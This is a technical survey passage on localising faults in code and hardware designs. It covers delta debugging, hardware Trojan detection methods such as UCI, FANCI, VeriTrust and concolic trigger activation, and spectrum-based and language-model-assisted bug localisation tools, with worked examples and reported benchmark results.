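Ambiguity, where a failure has two independent causes, is fairly harmless because delta debugging returns one of them, and the programmer can fix it and search again. The Mozilla page contained several tags of the kind that crashed the browser, and ddmin returned only one.

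Inconsistency is more serious, and Zeller calls it the most important practical problem. A change may depend on an earlier one that is missing, the program may not compile, or it may compile and then not run properly. Hansson and Granath show that if a test script counts all such problems as failures, the search can identify the wrong change. In their example, number 7 of eight successive changes is faulty, but changes 5 to 8 do not work without 1 to 4. The test fails with changes 5 to 8, then with 5 and 6, then with 5 alone, so the search wrongly identifies change 5 as the cause.

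They conclude that delta debugging goes wrong when changes build on one another. But in 1999 Zeller had already suggested avoiding this by marking any set that lacks an earlier change as unresolved without testing it. The search then becomes a binary search through the history. On 344 edits to DDD, using the edit dates in this way cut the tests from 31 to 12.

The test also has to recognise the original failure. *Delta Debugging*, a tutorial on shrinking programs, warns that if any compiler error counts as a failure, the search may end with a trivial syntax error. Zeller measured a similar effect by feeding random characters to Unix programs. One file that crashed FLEX shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to happen at the same place, after the same function calls. The shorter file probably caused a different crash.

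### Nested code

Source code is nested, with expressions inside statements and statements inside functions, but ddmin treats it as a flat list. A useless pair of braces, `{}`, can therefore survive in a 1-minimal result, because removing either brace alone causes a syntax error.

In *HDD: Hierarchical Delta Debugging* (2006), Misherghi and Su use the nested structure of code to guide the search. Their tool parses the code into a tree and runs ddmin on one level at a time, from the top down. For a C program, it first finds which functions and global declarations are needed to reproduce the failure and discards the rest, along with everything inside them. It then does the same for the statements inside the remaining functions, and finally for the parts of those statements.

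On four C programs that crashed GCC, hierarchical delta debugging needed 86 to 191 tests, compared with 680 to 3,727 for ddmin. Its outputs were slightly smaller than ddmin's for three of the programs and about half the size for the fourth. The difference was greater on a 433-line XML file that crashed Mozilla. Character-by-character ddmin did not finish, and line-by-line ddmin took 1,092 tests to reach 92 lines. The hierarchical method reached eight lines in fewer than 130 tests. In the worst case, a flat file with no structure to exploit, the number of tests still grows with the square of the input's size.

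A single pass from top to bottom can also leave unneeded declarations behind. A variable's declaration often sits higher in the tree than the expressions that use it, so the search reaches the declaration first and can't remove it without breaking the code below. By the time the search has removed those uses, it has moved past the declaration. Misherghi and Su therefore repeat the whole procedure until a pass removes nothing more. On one of the C programs, repetition cut the result from 57 tokens (words and symbols) to 19.

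### Failures hidden behind other failures

Searching the changes between two versions requires an older version that passes the test. Sometimes no such version is known, and an older version may not reach the failure because it has a different bug or lacks a feature the test uses. *Iterative Delta Debugging* (Artho, 2010) handles such cases by working backwards through a project's history.

Suppose version 4 fails, and version 3 goes wrong in a different way. Artho's tool applies delta debugging to the differences between them and finds a small patch that makes version 3 fail as version 4 did. It applies this patch to version 2 and tests again. If version 2 has another problem, the tool computes a new patch. If patched version 1 then passes, the defect must have entered between versions 1 and 2, and delta debugging can narrow down the responsible change.

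The search always ends, but it may reach the project's first version without finding one that works. Artho selected 13 cases from several hundred bug reports across about 20 projects, and found working versions for some of them. Delta debugging may also remove code that a working version needs but the failing version does not, and the tool will then fail to identify a working version when it reaches one. The method depends on a revision history, which an AI-written design may not have.

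### Three different uses in hardware

Hardware engineers have used test-and-remove searches to shorten an input that makes a design fail, to find the edit that broke a design, and to shrink source code that makes a design tool malfunction. Only the search for a bad edit directly identifies faulty lines in the design.

*Simulation-based Bug Trace Minimization with BMC-based Refinement* (Chang, Bertacco and Markov, 2006) presents Butramin, a tool for shortening long simulation inputs. Random simulation may run for hundreds of thousands of cycles before it exposes a bug, and an engineer then has to work out which of those cycles mattered. Butramin removes a cycle from the recorded input, simulates the design again and keeps the shorter recording if the bug still appears. After three successful removals in a row, it tries removing two cycles at once. It doubles the number after each success and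 halves it after each failure.

Butramin also uses the circuit's state, which is the contents of its registers. If the same state occurs twice, the tool can cut everything in between. It then removes changes to individual input bits, and finally uses a formal solver to look for shortcuts between states. Chang and colleagues tested it on recordings of up to a million cycles and report that most shrank to a very small fraction of their original length.

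Some deletions produce inputs that the design would never receive. Without the reset, for example, a circuit may fail because it started in a meaningless state. Butramin therefore lets the user protect signals such as the reset and the clock, and it discards any shortened input that breaks the rules for legal inputs.

A failing run of version C could shrink in this way to a reset followed by one word, 305,419,896. This would reveal what activates the payload, but an engineer would still have to find the lines that contain it.

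Hansson and Granath, who work for the debugging company Verifyter, look for the bad edit instead. Chip designers store their work as a series of commits, each a set of edits that one engineer submits together. Hansson and Granath recommend finding the faulty commit by binary search, because each commit builds on earlier ones, and then using delta debugging on the lines within it, which have no such order.

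A study of 13,275 commits from two chip projects found that the median commit changed 7.5 lines, but the median commit that broke a test changed 27, so searching line by line would be useful for roughly half of the bad commits. Based on commit sizes, the study estimates that five to seven rounds of testing, each running several tests in parallel, would be enough to find one bad line in a range of 1,000 commits of typical size. The study did not time the method on real bugs, and its estimate assumes that a test already fails and that an earlier version passed it.

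Antmicro's *sv-bugpoint* (2024) shrinks designs written in SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, when they expose a bug in a simulator or another design tool. The user supplies a script that checks whether the bug still occurs. The program parses the design into a tree and removes parts of it. Early on, it tries removing large parts and parts that nothing else depends on, which helps keep the remaining code valid.

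Antmicro used it to shrink designs that had triggered bugs in Verilator, an open-source simulator. Two test cases of about 90,000 lines shrank to 200 and 31 lines. A third, of about 37,000 lines, shrank to about 200, and engineers then reduced it to 11 by hand. Because the fault in all three cases was in Verilator, the lines that remain after such a search may be correct hardware code and are not evidence of a Trojan.

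### The edits between versions A and C

Version C differs from version A in two edits. One adds line 18, which declares and computes `hit`. The other replaces line 19 with a line that uses `hit`. Suppose an engineer knows the trigger value and tests each combination with the input words 5, 3 and 305,419,896, using the totals from version A as the oracle:

| Edits applied to version A | Effect | Outcome |
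|---|---|---|
| none | the original module | pass |
| new line 18 only | computes `hit`, but nothing uses it | pass |
| new line 19 only | reads `hit`, but nothing declares it | unresolved |
| both | version C | fail |

The test passes with no edits applied and fails with all of them, so ddmin's starting condition holds. Neither edit makes the test fail alone, so ddmin returns both, and these are exactly the lines of the Trojan.

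In the unresolved test, the missing declaration of `hit` stops the file from compiling. Other missing declarations are more misleading because the file still compiles. Suppose the engineer shrinks the whole file instead of the list of edits, and deletes line 9, which declares `sum` as a 32-bit wire. Line 11 assigns a value to `sum`, and by default Verilog creates a one-bit wire for an undeclared name on the left of an `assign`. The register can then hold only 0 or 1. If the test accepted any wrong total as the failure, it would accept this deletion, and the search could isolate a bug created by the deletion instead of the Trojan.

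Because the two files differ by only two edits, an ordinary comparison would also have revealed the Trojan. Delta debugging becomes useful when the planted lines are mixed with other changes. Suppose a new release contains eight edits, six of them harmless and independent, and the new lines 18 and 19 are edits 6 and 7. The search follows the earlier table for changes 6 and 7, except that the versions with only edit 7 or only edits 7 and 8 do not compile. ddmin still isolates the two planted lines in 11 tests.

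If the engineer does not know the trigger value and the random words in the test miss it, the full set of edits passes, so ddmin's starting condition is not met. If the engineer ran ddmin anyway, it would divide the eight edits into two, four and then eight pieces, complete 26 tests without a failure, and return all eight edits, as it would for a release without a Trojan.

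## Searching for planted logic that no test activates, 2010 to 2018

Delta debugging could not isolate the planted edits when the tests missed the trigger value, because it needs a failure to work from and no test failed. Accidental bugs usually cause a failure, as in version B. Someone planting a Trojan can choose a trigger condition that ordinary tests almost never meet, so the design passes and nobody has a reason to start debugging.

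Accidental bugs can be rare too. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, mention a bug in Intel's Pentium processor that led to a recall of five million chips and cost $500 million. But nobody chose the conditions that triggered that bug to avoid the tests. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also point out in *VeriTrust* (2013) that tests check whether a circuit does what its specification requires and do not look for extra functions.

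### The chance of activating a trigger

The trigger in version C matches one 32-bit word out of 2³². If a test supplies *n* independent random words, the chance that at least one of them matches is:

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ ≈ n / 2³²

The approximation holds while *n* is much smaller than 2³². For a million words, it gives about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300.

It takes about 3 billion words to have an even chance of activating the trigger. A simulator processing 10,000 words a second would need three and a half days, while a hardware prototype running at 100 MHz would need 30 seconds. But at the activation probability of 6.4 × 10⁻²³ that Faruque and colleagues cite, even the prototype would need more than three million years.

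### Logic that never changed a value

Hicks and colleagues reasoned that a trigger that stays silent during testing leaves a different kind of evidence, namely logic that had no effect in any test. Statement coverage can miss such logic, as it does in version C. Their method, unused circuit identification (UCI), checks whether logic ever changed the data passing through it:

1. Draw a graph of how data flows between the design's signals and registers. List every pair of signals in which data flows from one to the other, whether directly or through other signals.
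2. Simulate the design's existing tests. In every clock cycle, compare the two values in each pair, allowing for any delay that registers add.
3. Remove a pair as soon as its values differ, because the logic between them has then had an effect.
4. Report the pairs that remain.

An engineer could replace the logic between any remaining pair of signals with a wire, plus registers to preserve the delay, without changing any test result.

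In version C, `total` equals `acc` in every cycle unless the trigger value arrives. UCI therefore keeps the pair (`acc`, `total`) and flags the logic on line 19. Replacing that logic with a wire gives `assign total = acc`, which is line 19 of version A.

The same tests can also cause a false alarm. If they reset the module only once, before UCI starts comparing values, `acc` always takes the previous value of `sum` from then on. UCI therefore also flags the reset logic on lines 14 and 15, which the module needs. Adding a test with a reset partway through would prevent this false alarm.

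Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on the core of Leon3, an open-source processor, with three Trojans. One gave ordinary programs operating-system privileges, one let them read and write any memory location, and one passed control to hidden code. The table shows how many suspicious pairs remained as the researchers added tests.

| Tests so far | Privileges | Memory access | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
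| None | 3,046 | 3,098 | 3,051 |
| Tests supplied with Leon3 | 103 | 110 | 103 |
| Plus official certification tests | 87 | 94 | 87 |
| Plus five tests by Hicks and colleagues | 39 | 46 | 39 |
| Remaining pairs that belong to the Trojan | 1 | 8 | 1 |

UCI flagged all three Trojans, but each final list also contained 38 harmless pairs. The last five tests had removed 48 others, more than half of the harmless pairs left at that point, so the length of the list depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Many of the 38 were in logic that switches between ordinary programs and the operating system. Hicks and colleagues suggest that their tests may have exercised this part of the processor least.

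Their system, BlueChip, replaces all the flagged logic with wires, so no engineer has to sort the real Trojans from the false alarms. It also adds a check that interrupts the processor whenever the removed logic would have acted. Software then carries out the interrupted instruction by other means. BlueChip stopped all three attacks, and the processor resumed normal work after two of them. In the third, the Trojan's internal state survived the interruption, so the processor kept interrupting itself. The added hardware slowed programs by about 1.4% on average, and the added software by about 0.3%. BlueChip is a practical way to handle false alarms, but it does not identify which of the flagged lines someone planted.

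### Inputs with almost no influence

Unlike UCI, which depends on the engineer's tests, FANCI (Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan, 2013) needs no tests because it examines what the logic could do under every input. As Piccolboni, Menon and Pravadelli (2017) explain in *Efficient Control-Flow Subgraph Matching for Detecting Hardware Trojans in RTL Models*, FANCI uses truth tables to calculate a control value, which measures how much an input affects an output. It then flags signals with values below a chosen threshold.

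For an output with *n* input bits, the control value of one bit is the share of settings of the other *n* − 1 bits for which flipping that bit changes the output:

control value = settings in which the flip matters / 2ⁿ⁻¹

In version C, flipping the lowest bit of `data` changes `hit` only if the other 31 bits already match the trigger value. Only one of their 2³¹ possible settings matches, so the lowest bit's control value for `hit` is 1/2³¹, or about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the other 31 bits has the same control value. Flipping any bit of `data` always changes `parity`, so each bit's control value for `parity` is 1.

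A full truth table for `hit` has more than four billion rows, and each additional input doubles that number. FANCI therefore uses approximate truth tables.

Legitimate logic can have equally small control values. In line 11, which adds `acc` and `data`, the lowest bit of `data` affects the highest bit of `sum` only when a carry passes through every position in between, which also has a 1 in 2³¹ chance of happening. The adder as a whole still differs from the trigger, because the highest bits of `acc` and `data` always affect the highest bit of `sum`, while no bit of `data` has much influence on `hit`. But a harmless circuit that responds to one particular 32-bit address makes the same kind of comparison as line 18 and has the same control values throughout.

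In *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra measured FANCI's false alarms on seven infected netlists. FANCI wrongly flagged 24 of the 310 gates in the smallest netlist and 701 of the 70,162 gates in the largest, where five gates belonged to the Trojan. It flagged roughly 1% to 8% of each circuit, and it also flags gates in circuits that have no Trojan.

FANCI's ranking did not always put Trojan gates near the top. In the netlist S35932-T200, which has 16 Trojan gates among 5,445, none of FANCI's top 20 suspects was a Trojan gate. Farahmandi and colleagues found this when comparing FANCI with their own algebraic method, which produced far fewer false alarms but requires a trusted specification. They acknowledge that this requirement makes the comparison unfair.

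### Inputs the tests never needed

VeriTrust, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses both test results and truth tables. It looks for inputs that could be disconnected from an output without changing anything the tests observed:

1. Run the tests and record which rows of an output's truth table occurred.
2. Mark every other row as a "don't-care", meaning that its result may be either 0 or 1.
3. Check whether some inputs then become redundant, so that changing them never needs to change the output.
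4. Flag any output with a redundant input, because that input may belong to a trigger.

In version C, one bit of `total` depends on 33 input bits: the matching bit of `acc` and all 32 bits of `data`. Only two rows of its truth table contain the trigger value, one for each value of the `acc` bit. If those rows are don't-cares, the simplest function that fits the other rows copies the `acc` bit. All 32 bits of `data` are then redundant, so VeriTrust flags the output. Slicing had also shown the direct path from `data` to `total`, but gave no reason to suspect it.

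The complete table has 8.6 billion rows, so a million tests would miss nearly all of them. VeriTrust instead simplifies the output's logical formula and records which terms the tests exercise, since one term can cover a huge number of rows. For a bit of `total`, the simplified formulas have 66 terms. Of these, 64 require a single bit of `data` to differ from the trigger value, and random words exercise them almost immediately. The other two require all 32 bits to match, so only they remain as don't-cares.

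Zhang and colleagues prove that VeriTrust flags any Trojan that adds a function while leaving all the normal functions intact. Such a Trojan needs at least one input that the affected signal does not otherwise use. If a Trojan instead replaces part of the normal function, they expect ordinary tests to expose it. For the proof, they assume that the tests are trustworthy and that one of them would fail if the trigger fired.

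VeriTrust was tested on 33 Trojans from Trust-Hub and earlier papers, 24 in RTL and nine in netlists. The Trojans were moved into a design built around the OpenRISC processor, and its 17 supplied tests were run. VeriTrust flagged all 33, while UCI missed several, including four of the nine in netlists. A Trojan counted as detected if any part of its trigger or payload appeared on the list of suspects, which is a generous standard for localisation.

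VeriTrust made the tests take about 35% longer to run. Its final list of suspects was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude. Incomplete tests cause false alarms with VeriTrust too. For example, if no test resets the running-total module partway through, `reset` can look like a redundant input.

### Known shapes of trigger

Piccolboni and colleagues search the source code for known kinds of trigger, much as antivirus software searches for known viruses. Their library covers three kinds. A "cheat code" detects a particular value or sequence of values, a "dead machine" uses a state machine to detect a combination of conditions, and a "ticking timebomb" counts clock cycles.

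Their tool converts the design into a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of instructions without branches, and each edge leads to a block that may run next. The tool converts the library's triggers in the same way, then searches the design's graph for theirs. At this stage it compares only the shapes of the graphs, not the instructions. It also creates longer variants of each trigger, up to a set limit, and searches for those.

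Plenty of ordinary code has the same shape as a trigger, so the tool gives each match a confidence score between 0 and 1:

β = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + α₃c₃ + α₄c₄

Here c₁ measures whether the matched code uses its variables as the library trigger does, and c₂ whether it resets them in a similar way. The term c₃ compares how likely each branch is, and c₄ measures how many variables the code shares with a known payload. The weights α₁ to α₄ add up to 1 and depend on the kind of trigger.

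Slicing could have helped calculate the branch probabilities, because it shows how the variables in different conditions depend on one another. Piccolboni and colleagues decided against it because slicing algorithms "do not scale well with design complexity". They used a constraint solver instead, which counts how many input values satisfy each condition. For the comparison on line 18 of version C, the count would be one out of 2³².

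The tool found the Trojan in all 32 infected Trust-Hub designs, in under six seconds each. This was expected, since the library's triggers also came from Trust-Hub. The scores are more informative, because some designs also had about 80 false matches. The real Trojan scored higher than every false match in 28 designs. In the other four, at least one false match scored as high or higher. Those four had the simplest kind of cheat code as a trigger, with a single branch, which gives the tool few features to compare. The trigger in version C is of this kind.

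The tool also found all five Trojans in four infected versions of a larger design that combines several encryption circuits with a processor. In a clean version, it reported 23 false matches with scores of up to 0.35. Two Trojans in the Trust-Hub designs had scored only 0.25, so any threshold high enough to exclude all the false matches would have excluded those Trojans too.

### What a flag proves

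Each of these methods flags a property that triggers often have. Harmless code can have the same property:

| Method | What a flag means | Harmless code that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | The logic changed no value in any test | A reset that no test used partway through |
| FANCI | The inputs can rarely affect the signal | A check for one particular address |
| VeriTrust | The test results can be explained without this input | A `reset` input that the tests barely used |
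| Pattern matching | The code has the shape of a known trigger | An ordinary `if` statement that checks for one value |

A flag is a reason to inspect the code, but it is not evidence that anyone planted it. In the first Leon3 experiment, only one of the 39 remaining pairs belonged to the Trojan.

Malik's method simulates a netlist, measures how closely the activity of neighbouring signals is correlated, and groups the signals into clusters. Trojan logic tends to be separated out because it correlates only weakly with the rest of the circuit. In an encryption circuit with 164,800 gates and storage elements, the method flagged 92% of the Trojan and only 2% of the clean logic, but in a circuit that large, 2% amounts to about 3,300 false alarms.

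An unflagged design is not necessarily clean either. Later researchers built Trojans that UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust missed. Piccolboni and colleagues reply that users can extend a pattern library by adding a Verilog or VHDL model of each new Trojan's trigger. They detected a variant of one kind of Trojan that had escaped UCI. But they accept that the tool can recognise a trigger only if the library contains it or a close variant.

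Hicks and colleagues make a more general argument for watching what happens during testing. A Trojan either affects the outputs during the tests and risks causing a failure, or leaves them unchanged and may look unused. The argument holds only if the tests properly check the affected outputs.

### Making rare branches run

A test that activates the suspicious logic is more useful than a flag, because it lets an engineer see what the logic does. *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution* (Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to generate such tests for RTL designs. The method adapts concolic testing, a software technique that alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving equations for inputs that would make it take a different path.

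The method first simulates a design with random inputs for a million clock cycles and records which branches run. Any branch that never runs becomes a target. It also rewrites rarely activated assignments as branches, so that a trigger in an `assign` statement becomes a target too. If one target lies inside another, the method drops the outer one, since any test that reaches the inner branch also reaches the outer one.

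For each remaining target, the search then works as follows:

1. Work backwards from the target through the control-flow graph, counting how many steps away each branch is.
2. Simulate the design and record the conditions that determined the path it took.
3. Find the branch not taken that is closest to the target, and reverse the condition that led away from it.
4. Ask a constraint solver for inputs that satisfy this new condition and all the conditions before it.
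5. Simulate the design with those inputs, and repeat until the target runs or no branches are left to try.

In version C, the million random words will almost certainly leave `hit` at 0, so the case where `hit` becomes 1 is a target. The next simulation records that `data` was not equal to 305,419,896. Reversing that condition gives an equation with one solution, the trigger value, which the solver returns. The 1 in 2³² odds of guessing this value do not matter because the solver derives it from the code. Ahmed and colleagues give a more extreme example from Trust-Hub, AES-T1000, whose trigger matches a single 128-bit value. Their method covered its two rare branches in under four seconds.

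They tested the method on 16 infected designs, nine of which they built to see how it scales. The random simulation left one to nine rare branches in each design, far fewer suspects than UCI or FANCI typically produced. The generated tests covered every rare branch in 15 designs and five of six (83%) in the other.

The largest design, which had about 1.69 million lines of code after the tool merged its modules into one, took 14 minutes. Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with EBMC, a model checker that considers every possible path up to a fixed number of clock cycles. EBMC was slightly faster on one of the smaller designs but ran out of memory on the four largest, which had about 890,000 lines or more. Concolic testing needs less memory because it follows one path at a time.

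Ahmed and colleagues note that signals flagged by FANCI or VeriTrust could also serve as targets for test generation. Even with a long list of suspect signals, an engineer would then not have to judge every one by reading the code.

Their results measure how many rare branches ran, which can differ from how many Trojans an engineer would have recognised. A rare branch may contain legitimate code, such as the response to an unusual error, so an oracle is still needed to decide whether the output is correct. For version C, the generated test makes `total` differ from the reference design in a particular cycle. This gives slicing a signal and a cycle to start from, and delta debugging the failing run that ddmin requires. Without version A or some other statement of what `total` should be, an engineer could not tell that its value was wrong.

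Even with a reference design, the new test could pass while activating a payload that only drains the battery. The method also cannot find Trojans that are always on, because they have no rare branch to activate. For those, Ahmed and colleagues recommend measuring physical effects such as power consumption, or looking for unused circuits.

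## Localising accidental bugs in larger designs, 2022 to 2026

Localisation should be easiest when a bug is accidental and a test already fails, because the engineer has a wrong output and the cycle in which it appeared, and does not need to find a dormant trigger first. Since 2022, researchers have tried tools on such bugs in designs ranging from a 25-line decoder to a 19,000-line processor. The better tools usually rank a faulty line among the first five suspects in small designs, but the best tool did so for only about a quarter of the bugs in the processor.

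### Tracing back from wrong outputs

CirFix is a tool that repairs Verilog automatically, and it uses a form of slicing to choose which code to change. Santiesteban, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *CirFix*, extend the 2022 conference paper that introduced it. The tool simulates the faulty design and compares its outputs with the expected values, normally once per clock cycle. Any output with a wrong value goes into a mismatch set. The tool then makes repeated passes through the code:

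1. Mark every assignment that writes a signal in the mismatch set.
2. Mark every conditional statement that contains a signal in the mismatch set.
3. Add all the signals in the marked code to the mismatch set.
4. Stop when a pass adds no new signals.

The CirFix paper gives the example of a 4-bit counter with an overflow bit. The line that should clear this bit on reset is missing, so the bit starts with an undefined value. CirFix marks the only assignment to the overflow bit and the `if` statement around it. Because that statement tests the counter's value, CirFix adds the counter to the mismatch set, and the next pass marks the code that updates the counter. This code includes the reset branch, so the slice can lead an engineer to where the missing line belongs, even though it cannot contain the line itself.

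For version B of the running-total module, the rules mark lines 11, 14, 15, 17 and 19. This is the static slice without the clock header on line 13.

CirFix does not rank the code it marks. Santiesteban and colleagues argue that because hardware runs in parallel, every marked assignment is equally likely to be at fault. But the marked set can be large. In their largest design, an error-correcting decoder, 10 of 11 possible signals were mismatched, and the final set contained 114 elements. When the researchers deliberately started from all 11 signals, including the correct one, the set grew only to 124, so the original run had already marked nearly everything the tool could reach.

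The researchers tested CirFix on 32 bugs that three hardware experts had added to open-source designs, drawing on their own experience. It found repairs that passed the tests for 21 of the bugs, and the researchers judged 16 of those repairs correct. CirFix also uses delta debugging, but only to remove unnecessary edits from a repair it has already found.

A separate study with 41 students tested whether highlighting the marked code helps people find faulty lines. Students who saw the highlighting identified faulty lines with an average F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.29 for those who did not. They also took longer, about 300 seconds instead of 239. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study excluded bugs for which CirFix marked more than 100 lines, so it did not test the long slices that larger designs tend to produce.

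### Scoring statements by the tests that run them

Spectrum-based localisation produces a ranking. It compares how often each statement runs in failing and passing tests, and treats a statement as suspicious if it runs mostly in failing ones. *Wit-HW* uses a common scoring rule, the Ochiai formula:

suspiciousness = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the statement, n_f is the number of failing tests that do not, and e_p is the number of passing tests that run it. The score is 1 for a statement that runs in every failing test and no passing test.

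Consider a small arithmetic unit that should add or subtract, depending on an operation code, but adds in both cases by mistake. An engineer runs five tests:

| Test | Operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 1 | pass |
| 2 | 6 + 3 | pass |
| 3 | 7 − 0 | pass |
| 4 | 7 − 2 | fail |
| 5 | 4 + 1, then 7 − 2 | fail |

Test 3 runs the faulty statement but passes, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result. The scores are:

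| Statement | e_f | n_f | e_p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of operation | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 / √(2 × 5) = 0.63 |
| Addition | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 / √(2 × 3) = 0.41 |
| Subtraction (faulty) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 |

The faulty statement comes first, even though one test ran it without failing.

The method works only if the faulty statement runs in some tests and not in others. In version B, lines 11, 17 and 19 all run in both passing and failing ordinary tests, so they get the same score. The planted lines 18 and 19 of version C operate in every cycle, so they also score the same as the legitimate addition on line 11.

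Tarsel, from 2022, was the first tool to apply spectrum-based localisation to hardware description languages. Hardware engineers often have just one failing test, so Tarsel divides that test by time. It compares the statements that ran around the moment of the error with those that ran when the outputs were still correct.

### Faults that act before the error shows

Dividing a test by time causes trouble when a register delays the error. Tang and colleagues give the example of a state machine, a circuit that moves between numbered states. In cycle 1, a line that should set the register `next_state` to S1 sets it to S2 instead. In cycle 2, another line copies the wrong value into the register `state`, which drives the output, and the test fails.

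A tool that looks at cycle 2 finds the line that did the copying, but that line is correct. The faulty line may not run in that cycle. Each wrong output in a later cycle adds to the suspicion on whatever correct code is running then.

This delay accounts for much of the difference between Tarsel's results on combinational and sequential designs. In *Wit-HW*'s tests, Tarsel ranked the faulty statement first for nine of 12 bugs in two small combinational designs and for none of 14 in small sequential designs.

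### Generating similar tests that pass

Wit-HW, a tool from 2025, addresses the shortage of tests by generating more. It randomly changes the failing test's inputs in a few clock cycles, looking for variants that pass. A passing variant that runs nearly the same code as the failing test is useful because most of that code is then unlikely to contain the bug.

The tool measures similarity between tests by comparing how many times each statement ran and the sequence of values in each register, allowing the same values to occur at different times. It favours changing the tests most similar to the original failure, at cycles where earlier changes produced varied tests. Variety matters because nearly identical passing tests would all clear the same statements of suspicion.

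After 100 attempts, the tool keeps the ten passing tests most similar to the failing one and applies the Ochiai formula. With only one failing test, each statement that test ran scores 1 / √(1 + e_p), where e_p is the number of those ten passing tests that also ran it. The score is 1 if none of the ten ran the statement and 0.30 if all of them did.

The evaluation covered 41 bugs in ten designs. A correct copy of each design served as the oracle, but the tool saw only its outputs. The table shows how many bugs each tool placed in the Top-1, Top-5 and Top-10:

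| Designs | Bugs | Wit-HW | Tarsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational, 25 to 37 lines | 12 | 9 / 11 / 12 | 9 / 11 / 12 |
| Small sequential, 56 to 132 lines | 14 | 8 / 11 / 14 | 0 / 3 / 6 |
| Larger, 420 to 4,366 lines | 15 | 3 / 8 / 10 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| All | 41 | 20 / 30 / 36 | 9 / 16 / 22 |
| All, per cent | | 49 / 73 / 88 | 22 / 39 / 54 |

Extra tests made no difference in the combinational designs, where Tarsel already did well, but they helped a great deal in the other designs. Accuracy still fell as designs got larger. Wit-HW ranked the faulty statement first for 57% of the bugs in small sequential designs and 20% in the larger ones.

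Much of the improvement came from having more tests of any kind. A version of Wit-HW that generated tests at random, without aiming for similarity or variety, still placed 14, 24 and 33 bugs in the Top-1, Top-5 and Top-10. The full version took about 46 seconds per bug on average, compared with under two seconds for Tarsel.

Wit-HW was also tested on 13 real bugs from open-source projects. It ranked the faulty code first for one bug and joint first for five more, placed it in the top 10 for three others, and failed on four. In one failure, an `assign` statement used the wrong constant. The statement ran in every test, so no passing test could separate it from the rest of the code. In another case, two reset branches always ran together, so the tool could not identify which was at fault.

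### Estimating when the fault acted

Pecker, the tool that Tang and colleagues published in 2026, keeps the original test and tries to work out when the fault took effect. It builds a dependence graph in which registers have their own nodes, then traces back from the first wrong output. For each statement, it estimates the smallest number of cycles that an error there would need to reach an output. Subtracting this delay gives the cycle to examine:

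suspected cycle = first failing cycle − estimated delay

In version B, one register lies between line 11 and the output, so the estimated delay for line 11 is one cycle. The first wrong total appears in cycle 2, so Pecker would examine line 11 in cycle 1, when the mistake took effect. No register lies between line 19 and the output, so Pecker would examine that line in cycle 2.

Pecker then ignores all cycles after the suspected one, because a corrupted register may have affected them. It ranks statements first by whether they ran in their suspected cycle, and then by how rarely they had run before. The suspected cycle can be wrong, since an error may take a longer route through the circuit, but it matched the true cycle in 88% of cases on average.

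Pecker placed 21 of 41 bugs in the Top-1, 33 in the Top-3 and 35 in the Top-5. Discarding the later cycles mattered most for the Top-1 count, which fell to 13 without this step and to 18 without the estimated delays.

It would be easy to set these figures beside Wit-HW's, because both papers use 41 bugs. But the bugs are not the same:

| | *Wit-HW* | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 10 | 12 |
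| Bugs in combinational designs | 12 | 12 |
| Bugs in small sequential designs | 14 | 18 |
| Bugs in larger designs | 15 | 11 |
| Tarsel, Top-1 / Top-5 | 9 / 16 | 11 / 24 |
| Wit-HW, Top-1 / Top-5 | 20 / 30 | 16 / 20 |
| Pecker, Top-1 / Top-5 | not tested | 21 / 35 |

The benchmark that Tang and colleagues used has fewer bugs in larger designs, which should make it easier. Tarsel did better on it, but Wit-HW did much worse. The mix of bugs cannot fully explain the drop, because Wit-HW also did worse on the two combinational designs, which supplied six bugs each in both papers. Its Top-5 count on those designs was 11 in its own evaluation and nine when Tang and colleagues ran it. Random test generation or a different set-up may account for some of the difference.

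Pecker clearly beat Wit-HW in the only direct comparison, but Pecker's developers ran it. Pecker is also less accurate in larger designs: it placed 17 of 18 bugs from small sequential designs in the Top-5, but only six of 11 from the larger ones.

### A processor of 19,000 lines

The largest design in those two benchmarks has 4,366 lines. *Debug Like a Human* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies Ibex, a complete open-source processor core with about 19,000 lines of SystemVerilog. A processor works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. A record of which lines ran in a given cycle therefore includes lines run for neighbouring instructions as well as the failing one, which weakens spectrum-based methods.

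The tool BluesFL combines a dynamic slice with a language model. It first divides the code into blocks. Each `always` block, each module port, and each group of `assign` statements that pass data to one another becomes one block. In Ibex, 99% of the blocks have 200 lines or fewer.

Next, the tool runs a test program on the processor and on a software reference model, and compares the two after each instruction. The first mismatch gives a wrong signal and a cycle *t*. The slicing algorithm, called Blues, works backwards from there:

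1. Find the block that computes the signal.
2. If the block is combinational, continue from the inputs that determined the signal in cycle *t*.
3. If the block has a clock and assigned the signal in cycle *t* − 1, continue from the inputs it used in that cycle.
4. If the block has a clock but did not assign the signal, the register kept its old value. Continue from the same register in cycle *t* − 1.
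5. Record each block together with its cycle, and repeat until the trace reaches the start of the simulation.

In step 4, the algorithm follows a register's old value when the register keeps it, but not the condition that prevented an update. If the bug wrongly blocks an update, the slice could omit the code that computes that condition.

The language model then moves through the slice. At each block, it receives the code and a list of the signals that fed into the result. It can request the signals' recorded values, move to the block that computed one of those signals, add the current block to a list of suspects, or stop. At the end it gives each suspect a confidence score, and these scores determine the ranking.

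Liu and colleagues describe one search in detail. They had planted a bug in Ibex's arithmetic unit that made a jump instruction go to the wrong address. The symptom did not obviously point to arithmetic. The slice contained 357 of Ibex's 1,329 blocks (27%), and the model read 22 blocks.

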